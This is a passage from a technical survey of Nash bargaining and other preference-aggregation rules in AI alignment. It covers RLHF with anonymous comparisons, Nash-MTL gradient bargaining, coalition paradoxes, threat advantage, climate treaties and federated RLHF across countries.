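Methods that fit a reward to each group need to know which group each comparison came from. Without labels, a developer can't even calculate the average reward. Suppose that everybody in one population chooses answer X over answer Y 60% of the time, a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of X. In a second, divided population, 80% of people choose X 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10 in favour of X, and the other 20% choose X only once in a thousand times, a gap of 6.91 in favour of Y. X wins 60% of the comparisons in both populations, but the average gap in the divided population is 0.50 in favour of Y because the minority's preference is so strong.

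Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. The limit also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a reward. With anonymous data, DPO favours answers with higher Borda scores, as pooled reward models do.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the resulting loss by asking how total welfare would change if the developer gave slightly more weight to one person's judgement of one query. If the policy already maximised total welfare, no such change would affect it. Anonymous RLHF guarantees only that these effects average to zero, so giving more weight to some people's judgements could still raise total welfare, while giving more to others' could lower it.

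Shirali and colleagues show how to partly correct DPO when the developer knows that the same person made two of the comparisons. They also design a version of DPO that finds the right policy given unlimited data, provided that every type of user judges every pair of answers. This version learns only from pairs on which all the types agree, and the researchers prove that no version with the same guarantee can use the other pairs. A developer who wants to learn from disagreements therefore has to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources but is also required for bargaining.

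### Tests on language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full procedure on a large language model, using a Nash bargain between labelled groups of real people and measuring gains from a reference policy. All the leading labs use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), but none has publicly said it trains its main models on a bargain between groups.

Researchers have tested some related rules. In 2022 work cited by Zhong and colleagues, Bakker and others fine-tuned language models to find consensus among people with different opinions. They used a family of welfare functions that runs from the average to the worst-off rule, with the Nash product in between. Mukherjee and colleagues also experimented with language models, but used the worst-off rule.

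Xiong and Singh use a procedure close to this one with LLaMA2-7B, a small model by current standards. The parties are three objectives, harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, each with its own reward model. They first train a separate model for each objective. They then combine the three models' probabilities using a set of weights, measure the resulting rewards on 100 examples, and adjust the weights, stopping after seven rounds. Changing the weights requires no retraining, so the repeated updates of a Nash bargain would also take much less computation with this method.

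They tested a rule halfway between the sum and the Nash product, with a target for the combined reward. Their method came closest to the target in nine of ten settings, though its advantage varied. When harmlessness and helpfulness had equal weight, it came much closer than the next best method, with a distance of 0.015 against 0.078. With harmlessness and humour, the difference was negligible (0.720 against 0.723). Under the worst-off rule, their method beat MaxMin-RLHF on one pair of objectives and did slightly worse on the other. They also simulated two groups that combined the objectives differently. In seven of ten settings, their method came closer to satisfying both groups than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF did.

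The usual approach, combining the rewards first and then training on the result, did poorly. The rule for combining them requires positive rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced negative ones with zero. They suspect this left the model with nothing to learn from where rewards were negative. A Nash bargain would have a similar problem, since the logarithm of a negative gain is undefined.

Blair and Larson use the Nash product to write statements on behalf of people who disagree. A language model represents each person, and the person's utility for a statement is the probability that this model would write it. The method finds the lottery over statements with the largest product of expected utilities, then converts it into probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of a word). They tested this on an artificial example with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which makes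 81 statements. No coalition could use its own share of the probability to improve on the Nash lottery, however polarised the preferences were, but coalitions could improve on the statement with the largest total utility and on choosing at random.

The method has to list all possible statements, and even with three choices for each token, a 50-token statement has about 7 × 10²³ versions. Blair and Larson therefore produce a single statement by searching for one that is good for the worst-off person. On that measure, their search did better than the Habermas Machine, a system that generates whole statements and then puts them to a vote.

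Stakeholders could also bargain over a few settings instead of the model's answers. In the 2026 study *Bargaining Over Bias*, 20 simulated stakeholders negotiate how much disparity between groups an AI system may show, how heavily to weigh harms, and how much accuracy to give up. A protocol called Median-then-Nash uses medians to narrow the range of proposals, then applies Nash bargaining within that range. Over 150 rounds, it achieved a total satisfaction of 4.06, against 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone, and it always reached an agreement, while a rule requiring unanimity never did. Comparing totals somewhat favours Median-then-Nash, because the Nash solution is not designed to maximise the total. The score measures only how satisfied the simulated negotiators were with the settings, not how the resulting system would treat people.

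## Bargaining over gradient updates

Machine learning researchers have mostly used the Nash solution to choose a single update to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than to choose a whole policy. The parties are training objectives, such as accuracy and brevity, and the fallback is no update. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called Nash-MTL, for models that learn several tasks at once.

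Each objective has a gradient, the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. The gradient's length is the rate of improvement. The usual training method adds up the gradients and takes a small step in the direction of their sum. An objective with a long gradient then dominates the step, which may worsen performance on the others.

### Deriving the update

Let g₁, …, g_K be the gradients of K objectives and Δ a proposed update. The utility of Δ to objective i is the inner product g_i·Δ, which estimates how much Δ would improve that objective when Δ is small. An update is allowed if its length is at most some small ε. Making no update gives every objective zero utility, so each objective's gain equals its utility. The feasible set is convex even without lotteries, because the average of two allowed updates is also allowed and gives each objective the average of its two utilities.

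The Nash solution maximises log(g₁·Δ) + … + log(g_K·Δ), and the best update follows in three steps:

1. Doubling an update's length doubles every gain, so the best update has the full length ε. Only its direction remains to be found.
2. The sum of logarithms rises fastest in the direction g₁/(g₁·Δ) + … + g_K/(g_K·Δ). At the best update, this direction must be parallel to Δ. Otherwise, turning Δ slightly towards it would increase the sum.
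3. Apart from its length, the update is therefore a weighted sum α₁g₁ + … + α_K g_K, where each weight α_i is 1/(g_i·Δ), the inverse of that objective's gain.

These are the implicit weights of any Nash solution. The gains depend on the weights, so Nash-MTL has to solve for all the weights together, which it does approximately during training.

Suppose the gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 1). Summing them gives an update of (3, 1). Nash-MTL weights them by 1/3 and 1, which gives (1, 1). This update improves the objectives by 3 and 1, the inverses of their weights. The table compares the two methods for updates of length 1 and adds a case where the second gradient is (−1, 1), so the objectives partly conflict.

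| Gradients | Method | Direction | Gain of objective 1 | Gain of objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | Sum | (3, 1) | 2.85 | 0.32 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | Nash-MTL | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (3, 0) and (−1, 1) | Sum | (2, 1) | 2.68 | −0.45 |
| (3, 0) and (−1, 1) | Nash-MTL | (0.41, 1) | 1.15 | 0.54 |

In the second case, the sum makes objective 2 worse, while Nash-MTL improves both objectives. Multiplying objective 1 by ten would change the sum in the first case to (30, 1) but leave the Nash-MTL direction at (1, 1). Navon and colleagues consider scale invariance the only Nash axiom that is not obviously natural for training, but argue that it is useful because it stops one large gradient from dominating.

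With two objectives, Nash-MTL rescales both gradients to the same length and adds them. With more than two, an objective's weight falls if the other gradients already help it and rises if they hinder it. But listing an objective twice still increases its influence. If a third objective is a copy of the first, the update changes from (1, 1) to (1.41, 1).

Giving the first objective twice the exponent of the second has the same effect. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) uses unequal exponents when some tasks exist only to help a model learn a main task. The method adjusts the exponents during training according to how much each task helps the main one on unseen data. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) uses the same weighted rule and calls the exponents budgets.

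### What the method guarantees

Navon and colleagues assume that, except at Pareto stationary points, the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. At a Pareto stationary point, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so no direction improves every objective. The assumption ensures that at any other point, some update improves every objective. It also excludes exact copies of an objective.

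If the losses (measures of error that training reduces) are smooth and bounded below, and the steps are small enough, no loss rises, and the losses converge to their values at a Pareto stationary point. If the losses are also convex, the model converges to a Pareto-optimal point. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so only the weaker guarantee applies to them.

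Neither guarantee determines which trade-off the model reaches. A series of small Nash bargains may also not reach the Nash solution of the whole problem. Suppose the model's two parameters are the amounts of effort that A and B receive, both starting at zero. Each update raises the two amounts equally, so the effort runs out at an even split, whereas bargaining once over the whole division would give A 2/3. If A had started with 0.4 and B with zero, the same updates would leave A with 0.7.

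The result also depends on how the developer parameterises the model. If the second parameter were the square root of B's effort, the same procedure would give A 0.618. This is because Nash-MTL limits the length of an update in parameter space, and that length depends on the parameterisation. Changing the units of utility doesn't affect the result.

### Multi-task benchmarks

Navon and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window. A single model trained with Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for a shared model trained in the ordinary way and 90% for separate models. When predicting 11 properties of molecules, Nash-MTL did best of the ten methods for training a shared model, but was still 62% worse on average than separate models. Minimizing the plain sum of the losses was 178% worse, and minimizing the sum of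 their logarithms, which ignores how the gradients interact, was 78% worse. Most of the improvement over the plain sum on this benchmark may therefore come from scale invariance.

Nash-MTL is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every objective. In the robot test it took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training. Recalculating the weights only once every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds but also lowered the success rate to 87%.

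Other researchers question whether such methods are necessary. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that the plain sum matched or beat more complex methods when they added standard techniques for stabilising training. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reports that a weighted sum with well-chosen weights can also match the more complex methods. According to *AutoScale* (2025), however, even efficient searches for those weights usually need several training runs, and a weighted sum can miss solutions where the Pareto frontier is not convex. Nash-MTL may therefore be most useful for choosing weights during a single run.

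### Accuracy, clarity and conciseness in language models

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine weighting methods, including Nash-MTL, in reinforcement training of language models. In the main experiment, models solved mathematics problems and earned three rewards, each 0 or 1:

- Accuracy: the final answer is correct.
- Clarity: the response shows its steps and marks its final answer.
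- Conciseness: the response is shorter than the average response so far in training.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, Nash-MTL made responses clearer and shorter, but accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak. Accuracy also fell under seven of the other methods, by up to 0.42, and the remaining one never learned the task. On a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, accuracy under Nash-MTL and these seven methods ended below its starting value of 0.48.

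The same procedure worked much better on Qwen3-1.7B, where Nash-MTL improved all three objectives. Apart from the method that again failed to learn, only the equally weighted sum lost accuracy. The choice of model therefore mattered more than whether the objectives were combined by bargaining.

Lu and Jiang also trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts with checkable instructions. "Helpfulness" here is just the word count, capped at 150, so it directly opposes conciseness. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

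| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

Helpfulness started at about 0.76, so on average Nash-MTL reduced it more than the sum did. Its results also varied far more between runs.

Unstable training explains only part of the fall in accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone, accuracy fell by 0.06 from its peak to 0.54, compared with a fall of 0.14 to 0.36 when they trained it on an equally weighted sum of all three objectives. The objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposing directions, so conflicting gradients don't explain the difference. Nash-MTL mainly helps when gradients conflict or differ greatly in length, so there may have been little for it to correct.

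Lu and Jiang offer two explanations. The first is a covariance law, under which a small training step improves an objective if answers with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that objective. Suppose a model gives a long, correct but unclear answer half the time, and a short, clear but wrong one the other half. If accuracy, brevity and clarity have equal weights, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3, so training makes the wrong answer more common. An exact Nash bargain would make no update, because any update that helped accuracy would hurt the other two objectives.

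But the law describes only one step, and the covariance can change as the model's answers change. The law also doesn't explain the main result, because accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from its peak even though the covariance for accuracy was negative for fewer than 1% of prompts.

The second explanation concerns the model. Training may get stuck near solutions that favour the easy objectives if the model rarely gives the best answer, if that answer has a low combined score, or if the effects of individual tokens on the gradient cancel out. This could explain why Qwen3 did better, but calculating the relevant quantities would take too much compute for modern language models.

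The experiment also differed from the conditions of Nash-MTL's guarantee. Lu and Jiang estimated gradients from batches of 32 prompts, used a constant learning rate and measured accuracy on new problems. Noisy gradient estimates could be a particular problem for Nash-MTL, since an objective that has nearly stopped improving has a small gradient and tends to get a large weight. The conciseness target also changed during training. As responses became shorter, the average length fell, so the model had to write even less to earn the reward.

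Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target for accuracy, final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.36 to 0.44, though conciseness got somewhat worse. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. The developer in effect decided that accuracy mattered more, which a symmetric bargain does not allow.

### Merging experts and assigning credit

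*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equations to merge the parameters of experts, the many smaller networks that make up some models. Normally, only a few experts process each input. The parties are the experts rather than objectives, and the difference between each expert's parameters and those of a shared base expert replaces the gradient.

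On DeepSeek-MoE, a model with 16 billion parameters, the method raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44.77 to 44.92 in one configuration. With the plain average of the experts as the disagreement point, instead of no change, the score was 44.93. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the choice of disagreement point hardly matters here. But the method itself changed the scores so little that this comparison could hardly have detected an effect. Developers also can't infer from it how to choose a disagreement point for bargaining among people.

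*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Nash bargaining to divide credit within an answer. Ordinary RLHF gives an entire answer one reward, so it's unclear which sentences earned it. The method replaces each sentence with alternatives and measures how the reward changes. It then treats the sentences as bargainers dividing the reward, and a small network splits each sentence's share among its tokens. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the resulting model won 53% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%.

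Chen and colleagues write that they use Nash bargaining because it divides the reward smoothly, symmetrically and independently of scale, "not for its game-theoretic interpretation". Other rules with these properties would also work. All the human preferences still enter through one pooled reward, so the method doesn't settle disagreements between people.

### When objectives represent groups of people

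Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining*, come closer to a bargain between people. They train models to predict, for example, whether someone will default on a loan. Demographic groups bargain over how much weight each training example should get, and each group's utility is the estimated fall in the model's average error on that group's validation data.

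Groups often benefit from the same changes, so their gradients may not be linearly independent. Zeng and colleagues derive the equation for the weights without assuming that they are. They still assume that some update helps every group. When the method can't find such an update, it switches to an ordinary fairness goal for that step.

Zeng and colleagues use bargaining only for the first 15 of 50 passes through the data. In the remaining passes, they train toward a chosen fairness goal, such as a small gap between groups or a low error for the worst-off group. In simulations, bargaining throughout training brought models to the Pareto frontier, but they tended to stay at points where groups had unequal errors. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Nash solution uses no information about the fairness goal.

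On a bank marketing dataset, adding the bargaining stage to a method that minimises the gap between age groups raised overall accuracy from 0.706 to 0.779 and reduced the gap from 0.039 to 0.029. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a credit dataset, the same change raised accuracy but widened the gap between the sexes from 0.017 to 0.033. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor results on that dataset to noisy validation data.

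Navon and colleagues call a Nash update "proportionally fair" because, if it were replaced with any other update, the percentage changes in the objectives' gains would average zero or less. In the example with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), switching from Nash-MTL to the sum raises the first gain by 34% and cuts the second by 55%. Whether this kind of fairness matters morally depends on what the objectives represent. Accuracy, clarity and conciseness may all matter to the same user, who has no reason to want them treated equally. A single helpfulness objective may also combine the preferences of many groups. A fair bargain between helpfulness and conciseness would not protect any of those groups from the others.

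If each objective is the reward of a different group, the method protects every group from losing in an update, as long as the estimates are accurate and the steps are small. But the fallback is always the current model and the method counts only gains over it, so a group that starts far behind gets no extra help to catch up.

Bargaining separately over each update can also stop groups from trading concessions across prompts. If a batch contains only one of the two prompts in a trade, no update helps both groups, so the trade can't begin. Including both prompts in every batch would solve this, but the developer would need to know which prompts the groups could trade concessions on.

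## Countries and companies as parties

Most of the parties so far have been groups that a developer sorted users into. Countries and companies can negotiate for themselves, sign agreements and sometimes build their own AI systems. They can also merge, split up and disagree internally, which makes it harder to determine what each one wants and how much it should count.

### Merging and splitting

Suppose three parties divide one unit of a model's effort. Each values effort linearly, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution gives each party 1/3. If two parties merge, the merged party gets 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of its members, while the outsider's share rises to 1/2. Harsanyi described this effect in 1977. Economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox because people usually expect to gain from bargaining together.

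A party can therefore gain by splitting. If two equal parties bargain over the unit and one splits into nine, the nine parts together get 9/10 of it instead of half. Countries rarely split for this reason, but a company can create subsidiaries at will.

In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues extended the Nash solution to parties that are themselves groups. Under their solution, forming a group does not benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains unless everybody agrees, but it can in other situations. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, they show that two cable operators in separate markets can gain bargaining power against broadcasters by merging. The merger does not reduce the number of bargainers in either market, since each has one buyer and one seller both before and after.

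The solution for groups maximises the product of everyone's gains, each weighted by an exponent. In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues calculate each person's exponent by dividing 1 by the number of groups and then by the number of people in that person's group. When two of the three parties merge, there are two groups, so each merged party has an exponent of 1/4 and the outsider has 1/2.

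Bergantiños and colleagues derive this solution from Nash's axioms by replacing symmetry with two conditions. One requires equal treatment for interchangeable members of the same group. The other requires every group to get the same total when the groups divide a fixed amount that everyone values linearly, and this condition produces the paradox. They also prove that five other solutions for games between groups give the same result in pure bargaining. They consider the paradox less relevant when people cannot leave their groups, as when countries negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions.

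Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox as the result of merging parties exchanging several "rights to talk" for one. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) interprets this right literally, as the right to make a proposal. If every group has the same chance of making the next proposal, a pair that merges loses one of its two chances. Vidal-Puga instead makes a group's chance proportional to its size. In one three-player example, two players get 1.135 each if they bargain separately. If they bargain as one, they get 1.125 each under equal chances and 1.167 each under proportional chances. In the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012) shows that proportional chances remove the paradox in all convex games, in which a player adds more to a coalition the larger it already is.

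A developer can get a similar effect with the weighted Nash solution by giving each party an exponent that it must divide among its parts if it splits. A party with an exponent of 1/2 gets half the unit, and two parts with exponents of 1/4 get the same half between them. But someone has to choose the exponents. Weighting countries by population favours large, poor ones, while weighting them by economic output favours rich ones. Companies could be weighted by measures such as revenue, users or staff, but they may be able to inflate some of these figures.

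*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) uses a consistency axiom and several other conditions to derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to c^α, where c is its number of members and α is at least zero. If α is 0, all groups count equally, and if it is 1, their power is proportional to their size. Splitting a group in half multiplies its total power by 2^(1−α). Groups therefore have a reason to split when α is below 1, a reason to merge when α is above 1, and no reason to do either when α is exactly 1.

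### Bargains between countries and between people

Suppose countries of 90 and 10 people share 100 units that everyone values linearly, and each country divides its share equally among its citizens. The table shows what the citizens get for three values of α.

| α | Large country's total | Per citizen | Small country's total | Per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.56 | 50 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 75 | 0.83 | 25 | 2.5 |
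| 1 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If the countries count equally, each citizen of the small country gets nine times as much as a citizen of the large one. A bargain among the 100 people would give everybody 1 unit, as α = 1 does. A treaty normally needs each state's own consent, whatever its size, but this does not by itself justify equal weights, because consent only requires that both countries gain something, and they do under all three values of α.

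Weighting countries by population is not enough when citizens of the same country disagree. Suppose 54 people in the large country want a model to give answer X to a prompt, and the other 36 want answer Y. All 10 people in the small country also want Y. Everyone values their preferred answer at 1, and the other answer and a refusal at 0. If the parties don't agree, the model refuses.

| Parties | Utility of the large country | Chance of X |
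|---|---|---|
| 100 people | – | 54% |
| Two countries, weighted by population | Average of its citizens' utilities | 70% |
| Two countries, weighted by population | Its majority's utility | 90% |
| Two countries, weighted equally | Its majority's utility | 50% |

If the large country's government represents only the majority, its 36 citizens who want Y add weight to X. In a bargain among people, they would have sided with the 10 people abroad. Averaging the citizens' utilities helps, but X still gets 70%, because the large country's average utility is at least 0.4 whatever the model answers. The Nash solution therefore treats the country as fairly well off, even though the people who want Y may get little.

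The two-level bargain would match the bargain among people if the large country's utility were a Nash product, p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, where p is the chance of X. But a country with this utility would strictly prefer some lotteries between the two answers to getting either answer for certain, which expected utility theory rules out.

### Deciding what a country or company wants

A bargaining solution needs a utility for every party, and a country may not have one. Munos and colleagues constructed a population in which each of three answers loses a majority vote to one of the others. No utility function can represent a cycle like that, so a country that decides everything by majority vote may have no coherent preferences. A company has a similar problem if its board, staff and shareholders want different things.

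An analyst could still assign a group a utility by using the preferences of its delegate, those of a typical member, or, as Chae and Heidhues do, a combination of all the members' preferences. A delegate is easy to ask but may have different aims from the people at home, and an election can replace the delegate and so change the reported utility. Combining preferences requires weights for the members, which repeats the aggregation problem inside each country.

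The parties may also have to report their beliefs. Under the efficient policies that Critch describes, a country gains weight over time if its forecasts turn out better than the other parties', so its future influence depends partly on who makes its forecasts.

Procedures for approving a deal can change its terms. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that negotiate over a fixed surplus, each of which must ratify the deal by a required majority. A group's total share rises with the majority it requires, but does not depend on the group's size. Delegating the negotiation to a few members lowers the group's total, because the other members will accept less. A country could get a better deal by making ratification harder, even if what its citizens want stays the same.

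Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* shows how a group can also reshape its preferences. Suppose one party values a share linearly, as A does, and two others value it by its square root, as B does. If they bargain separately, the Nash solution gives the first party 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If those two merge into one party with the same square-root utility, they get only 1/3 together, or 1/6 each.

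That loss depends on the merged parties having to act as one player. In Imai's model, they can instead sign a contract about dividing their proceeds and then bargain individually. If the contract pays one member in proportion to the square of the pair's total, that member's utility becomes linear in the total. The member then refuses low offers that the other would accept, and the pair gets 2/3. For example, if the payment is 0.6 times the square of the total, this member gets 0.27 and the other 0.40, so both do better than they would have alone. The contract has a similar effect to B's lie about its attitude to risk, except that it actually changes the member's preferences. Imai compares it to hiring a tough negotiator.

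Counting both countries and companies as parties also counts some people more than once, because the same person can belong to several parties. Suppose a country has 100 citizens, 10 of whom own a company. If the country and the company split 100 units equally and each divides its half equally among its members, an ordinary citizen gets 0.5 units, while a shareholder gets 0.5 as a citizen and 5 as an owner, or 11 times as much in total. Employees would also count twice if the company's utility included their interests, and someone who worked for a company, owned shares in it and voted would count three times.

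A developer could avoid this by treating only people as parties and consulting companies only about what is feasible. But companies own the models and the computers, and may not agree to a bargain that excludes them.

### When a company's utility is its profit

If companies care only about profit, their utilities are easier to define. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) studies a bargain between a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it to a particular field. Each company's utility is its share of the revenue minus its costs, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

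The companies first agree on how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how far to develop the model, and the specialist chooses how much to improve it. In the main version, revenue equals the model's final performance, and each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

Suppose a given improvement costs the specialist four times as much as it costs the generalist. If the generalist gets a share s of the revenue, it develops the model to a performance of s/2, and the specialist adds (1 − s)/8. The table shows the results under four rules.

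| Rule | Generalist's share of revenue | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.69 | 0.146 | 0.113 | 0.384 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.76 | 0.167 | 0.095 | 0.409 |
| Egalitarian | 0.62 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.359 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.083 | 0.425 |

How the parties divide the revenue affects how much revenue there is. Even a specialist who could dictate the terms would keep only 57% of it, because giving the generalist a smaller share would leave it too little reason to invest. Profits also have a common unit, so neither the egalitarian solution nor the sum of profits depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

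The bargaining model can include many specialists, each negotiating its own share. Laufer and colleagues find that each specialist invests in the AI model, sells it without improving it, or stays out. A specialist that stays out doesn't stop the others from reaching a deal. The generalist has more power because if it refuses to agree, every company gets its disagreement payoff.

Customers are not parties to this bargain, so it can be efficient for the companies without being good for the public. Customers would benefit most from a performance of 0.5, but that requires the generalist to get all the revenue, which leaves the specialist with no profit. All four rules lead to lower performance. The rule that maximises the companies' total profit comes closest here, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leads to better performance when the companies' costs are similar. Laufer and colleagues say that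 a measure of social welfare would have to balance the producers' interests against those of consumers and other people affected.

### Power and threat advantage

A country or company that could build its own AI system has a better fallback than one that couldn't. Suppose two countries can share 100 units if they cooperate, and value them linearly. The first could get 40 units alone and the second could get nothing. The Nash solution gives the first country its 40 units plus half of the remaining 60, so the countries end up with 70 and 30. The bargain thus reproduces the existing difference in power, wherever that power came from. (The coco value would also reward the first country for any damage it could threaten to do.)

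The philosopher John Rawls objected to this kind of result in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He discussed Richard Braithwaite's example of a pianist and a trumpeter who live within earshot of each other and must divide the evenings on which they play. The trumpeter minds less than the pianist if both play at once, so Braithwaite's rule gives him more evenings. Rawls thought that dividing benefits according to "threat advantage" was not a conception of justice, because it lacks a morally acceptable starting point. Brian Barry developed the objection in *Theories of Justice* (1989), arguing that if justice is only what self-interested parties would agree to given their power, people with nothing to offer and no way to cause trouble have no claim to anything.

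Defenders of bargaining reply that an agreement has to be worth joining. A country that expects 40 units from its own system will not accept 35 from a shared one, even if the shared one is fair. If it stays out, the weaker country gets nothing. An agreement that ignores power may therefore do less for weaker countries than one that takes power into account.

That reply supports giving the stronger country at least 40 units, but not 40 plus half of what remains. If the 40 units are only an outside option, the negotiation model of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky predicts 50 each, because an even split already gives the country more than 40. Ray and Vohra (2025) similarly treat coalitions' outside options as constraints on the agreement, not as amounts to subtract before dividing the rest.

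A developer who accepts Rawls's objection could start from equal fallbacks and raise a party's share only as much as needed to keep it in the agreement. This would still favour powerful parties, but by much less. The stronger country might not accept such a deal if it already ran its own system, because it could collect its 40 units throughout the talks. In that case, the same theory of negotiation predicts a split of 70 and 30.

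### Evidence from climate negotiations

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed 35 countries to binding emission cuts. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which almost every country has signed, each country sets its own pledge instead. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2018) compares a model of the Paris procedure with the symmetric Nash solution, which economists often use to describe negotiations like those over Kyoto.

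In Harstad's simplest example, two countries each choose how much to cut their emissions. A cut of x raises the other country's payoff by x and lowers the payoff of the country making it by x²/2. A country that gives the other's payoff a weight of w relative to its own therefore cuts its emissions by w. The symmetric Nash solution corresponds to w = 1, so both countries cut by 1 and each gain 0.5.

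Under the pledge procedure, each country proposes its own cut, and the agreement takes effect only if every country accepts the whole set of pledges. Otherwise, they try again later. When all countries know how patient the others are, each can always lower its pledge slightly without provoking a refusal, so nobody pledges anything. Uncertainty about the others' patience makes lowering a pledge risky, because one of them might prefer to wait for a better offer. Countries then pledge more, but under fairly general assumptions w remains below 1/2. Even with w = 1/2, both countries would cut by only 0.5 and gain 0.375.

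Each country's pledge maximises a weighted Nash product that gives the most weight to that country's own payoff. Because the weights differ between pledges, the pledges together are inefficient, and all the countries could gain if they all cut more.

Weak demands also attract more participants. Suppose a cut of size x by one country is worth x to every other participant. If five countries join an agreement with w = 1, each cuts by 4, for a total of 20. If eight join an agreement with w = 1/2, each cuts by only 3.5, but the total is 28. Harstad concludes that the pledge procedure is better when many countries might join but few would do so regardless of the procedure.

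The model fits several differences between the two agreements, such as Paris's larger membership and shorter commitment periods. But Harstad did not measure countries' payoffs, so this fit does not test whether either agreement matches a particular bargaining solution. The model does give a reason to doubt that countries will reach the symmetric Nash solution by themselves. If governments made separate pledges to limit their own AI development, the model would predict broad participation and weak limits.

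### Training on survey answers from many countries

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki trained small language models with countries as parties, though without a bargaining solution, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *APPA* (2026). Both studies use federated training, in which each participant keeps its own data and sends only results to a central server. This could make a shared model acceptable to countries that don't want to hand over their citizens' data.

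The data come from 2,554 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. Each country is one participant, whatever its population. The language model either estimates what share of people would choose each answer or ranks the answers by popularity. A small predictor then estimates each country's answers, and the country returns a reward based on how closely the model matches them. The targets describe all of a country's answers, so a national minority still affects them, which it would not in a bargain where a government reports only the majority's view.

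The server combines the rewards into one and uses it for ordinary reinforcement learning. Both studies compare using the average reward, the lowest reward and an adaptive rule, and the 2025 study also tests the highest reward. The adaptive rule tracks how well the model has matched each country and gives a larger multiplier to countries it has matched less well. A country whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets a multiplier 2.7 times as large. When the countries' rewards are nearly equal, the server uses the average instead.

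The adaptive rule multiplies each reward by the country's multiplier, exponentiates the results, averages them and takes the logarithm. This formula slightly favours unequal rewards on any single question. If two countries both have multipliers of 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 score 0.28, while two rewards of 0.5 score 0.25. The rule therefore depends on the changing multipliers to help countries that fall behind.

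The table shows the lowest score of any country on the ranking task in the 2026 study. "Start" is the model after fine-tuning on the most common answers but before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Start | Average | Lowest reward | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

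The adaptive rule did best for all three models, and its lead over the average on Gemma-2-2B accounts for the 28% improvement that Srewa and colleagues emphasise. Most other differences were smaller. When Gemma-2-2B estimated the distribution of answers, the lowest country scores were 0.843 with the adaptive rule, 0.812 with the average and 0.808 with the lowest reward. Training on the lowest reward did not produce a higher minimum than training on the average, which suggests that the results depend partly on how well each reward works as a training signal. The 2026 study also used demographic groups within the United States. On the ranking task, the lowest-reward rule protected the worst-off group slightly better than the adaptive rule for two of the three models.

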